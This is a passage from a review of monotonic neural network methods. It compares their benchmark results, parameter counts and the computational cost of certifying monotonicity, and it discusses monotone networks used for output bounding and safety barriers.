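*Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) uses the slope-limiting method from *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* and reports that it adds negligible computation.

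Kim and Lee (2024), in *Scalable Monotonic Neural Networks*, criticise earlier methods for slowing prediction or scaling poorly with network size. *Data-Driven Cohesive Zone Modeling within the Generalized Standard Materials Framework* (2026), which uses a version of their design in mechanics, describes each hidden layer as having three groups of neurons. One group receives the monotone inputs through weights of the form exp(w), which are always positive. The other two start from the unrestricted inputs and can have weights of any sign. The design resembles the monotone and free interface neurons of Liu and colleagues, except that it uses positive weights instead of a solver.

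### The same datasets since 2020

*Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) adds a design that learns a separate monotone curve for each connection instead of a single weight. The table follows three of the 2020 datasets, and the car data from COMET, through these later methods:

| Method | COMPAS | Blog Feedback (error) | Loan Defaulter | Auto MPG (error) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Liu and colleagues | 68.8% | 0.158 | 65.2% | – |
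| COMET | – | – | – | 8.81 |
| Runje and Shankaranarayana | 69.2% | 0.154 | 65.3% | 8.37 |
| *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* | 69.3% | 0.160 | 65.4% | 7.58 |
| Kim and Lee | 69.3% | 0.150 | 65.0% | 7.44 |
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 69.3% | 0.154 | 65.2% | 10.31 |
| Sartor and colleagues | 69.5% | 0.149 | 65.4% | 7.34 |
| *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* | 69.6% | 0.154 | 65.5% | 6.7 |

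These figures come from several papers rather than one controlled experiment. Runje and Shankaranarayana used Liu and colleagues' split into training and test data and copied the 2020 results unchanged. Sartor and colleagues also copied most of those results, but they list the certified network's error on Blog Feedback as 0.159 instead of 0.158, probably by mistake. The figures for *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* and for Kim and Lee are from the table by Sartor and colleagues, who probably took them from the original papers. Sartor and colleagues ran the sigmoid network with non-negative weights themselves.

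Runje and Shankaranarayana also averaged only the best five of ten runs. If the scores are normally distributed, this raises the expected average by about 0.74 standard deviations. On COMPAS, that is roughly 0.2 points, or half of their lead over the certified network.

The COMPAS scores run from 68.8 to 69.6 per cent, a difference of about ten people in the test set, which is too small to rank the methods reliably. The methods differ more clearly on Blog Feedback, where Sartor and colleagues' method has an error 6 per cent lower than the certified network's. The gap is larger on Chest X-Ray. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* reports 67.7 per cent with pretrained image features and 68.7 per cent with end-to-end training, compared with 62.3 and 66.3 per cent for the certified network. A smooth version of the min-max network scored higher still, at 67.9 and 70.1 per cent.

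Much of the weakness of the non-negative-weight baseline in the 2020 comparison probably came from combining those weights with ReLU. Liu and colleagues gave the baseline the same structure as their own networks, presumably including ReLU, and it scored 67.3 per cent on COMPAS, with an error of 0.168 on Blog Feedback. In a new run, Sartor and colleagues used sigmoids, which aren't convex. The COMPAS score rose to 69.3 per cent and the Blog Feedback error fell to 0.154, both better than the certified network's results.

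Changing the activation isn't always enough, since the same sigmoid network had the highest error in the table on the car data. *Learning Monotonic Probabilities with a Generative Cost Model* (2025) tested a basic network with positive weights on six datasets, including COMPAS, Blog Feedback and Loan Defaulter, and found that it did poorly on most of them.

Still, Runje and Shankaranarayana's networks have no negative paths once we flip the signs of decreasing features, and they predict at least as well as the certified networks on all three shared datasets. Accuracy on those datasets apparently did not require the negative paths that the solver made it possible to certify.

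Their networks were also much smaller, with 2,317 parameters on COMPAS compared with 23,112 for the certified network, 1,101 compared with 8,492 on Blog Feedback, and 177 compared with 8,502 on Loan Defaulter. With Loan Defaulter's 28 inputs, a plain network with one hidden layer has 30 parameters per hidden neuron, so 177 parameters are enough for about six neurons. A solver could check an ordinary ReLU network of that size almost instantly, without splitting it into blocks. If such a network can predict loan defaults about as well, there is no reason to certify a deep one for this dataset.

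### Monotone networks at larger scale

Two papers from 2026 use monotone networks to reduce the computation needed for other kinds of verification. In one, Fingerhut and colleagues get guaranteed output ranges from differences of two monotone networks.

Across seven configurations, these networks' R² scores, where 1 is a perfect fit, stayed within 0.011 of an unconstrained baseline. For eight-layer networks with one input, computing the range took 0.21 milliseconds, 256 times faster than CROWN and 20,600 times faster than α-CROWN, two established methods for bounding a network's output. The range was 5.1 per cent wider than α-CROWN's but narrower than CROWN's.

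The method did less well on shallow networks. In a separate test with two layers, its range was 5.9 times as wide as the range of sampled outputs, while zonotopes on the ordinary baseline network gave a ratio of 1.08. With eight layers, the ratio was 1.19 for the method and 1.38 for zonotopes. Fingerhut and colleagues tested only regression tasks.

To certify that a dynamical system never reaches an unsafe state, Alavi and colleagues train a monotone network as a barrier, a function that is low on the starting states and high on the unsafe ones, and whose value cannot cross a threshold in between as the system runs. If the system is also monotone, checking the corners of finitely many boxes is enough to prove that the barrier works everywhere.

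They certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables in 787 seconds, using 13,666 queries to a simulator. A traffic model with 1,000 variables took 542 seconds and 151,001 queries. On both, one of the two earlier methods they tried had not converged after 12 hours, and the other ran out of memory.

The number of inputs here is far larger than the 276 in Blog Feedback, but the method requires a system already known to be monotone and a suitable unsafe set, such as traffic density above a limit. Training can also fail to find a barrier, which leaves it unknown whether the system is safe. Checking a candidate barrier doesn't require an integer program, though.

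### Does certification cost too much?

Runje and Shankaranarayana call certification with solvers "computationally very costly", and Sartor and colleagues write that the computation required can be prohibitive. Neither paper gives timings to support this. The claim is hard to support for the two-layer networks of 2020, since the solver needed only seconds. Once a network is certified, its predictions take no more computation than those of any other network of the same size.

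COMET offers some evidence that certification is slow. Sivaraman and colleagues needed 48 minutes to find the pair of inputs with the largest violation for one monotone feature on the car data, but they used a different type of solver and solved a harder problem than checking whether any slope is negative. When COMET corrects a prediction, it fixes one of the two inputs, which shortens the search to a few seconds. It has to repeat this search for every prediction, so a lender scoring a million applicants would soon spend more time on corrections than on a single certificate.

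For small networks, retraining probably takes longer than running the solver. If λ starts at 1 and has to reach 10,000, each network needs five rounds of training. Trying six architectures could then take 30 rounds for each random seed, compared with six for a network that is monotone by construction. Runje and Shankaranarayana also make this point, which is stronger than their complaint about the solver. We can't say how much time retraining added without knowing how many rounds Liu and colleagues needed.

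For larger networks, the computation required becomes a serious problem. Splitting the network into blocks doesn't remove it, since a single wide block can be too hard to solve. Faster robustness verifiers should help, because Wurm shows that they can also check monotonicity, but their worst case is the same.

A lender building a new model has little reason to accept any of these drawbacks when a network designed to be monotone predicts as well. According to Tan, companies have already patented and deployed such networks for credit risk, in the form of recurrent networks with constrained weights. The solver is more useful to someone who has to check a finished network, such as a bank reviewing a model from an outside supplier, because changing the architecture would mean replacing the model.
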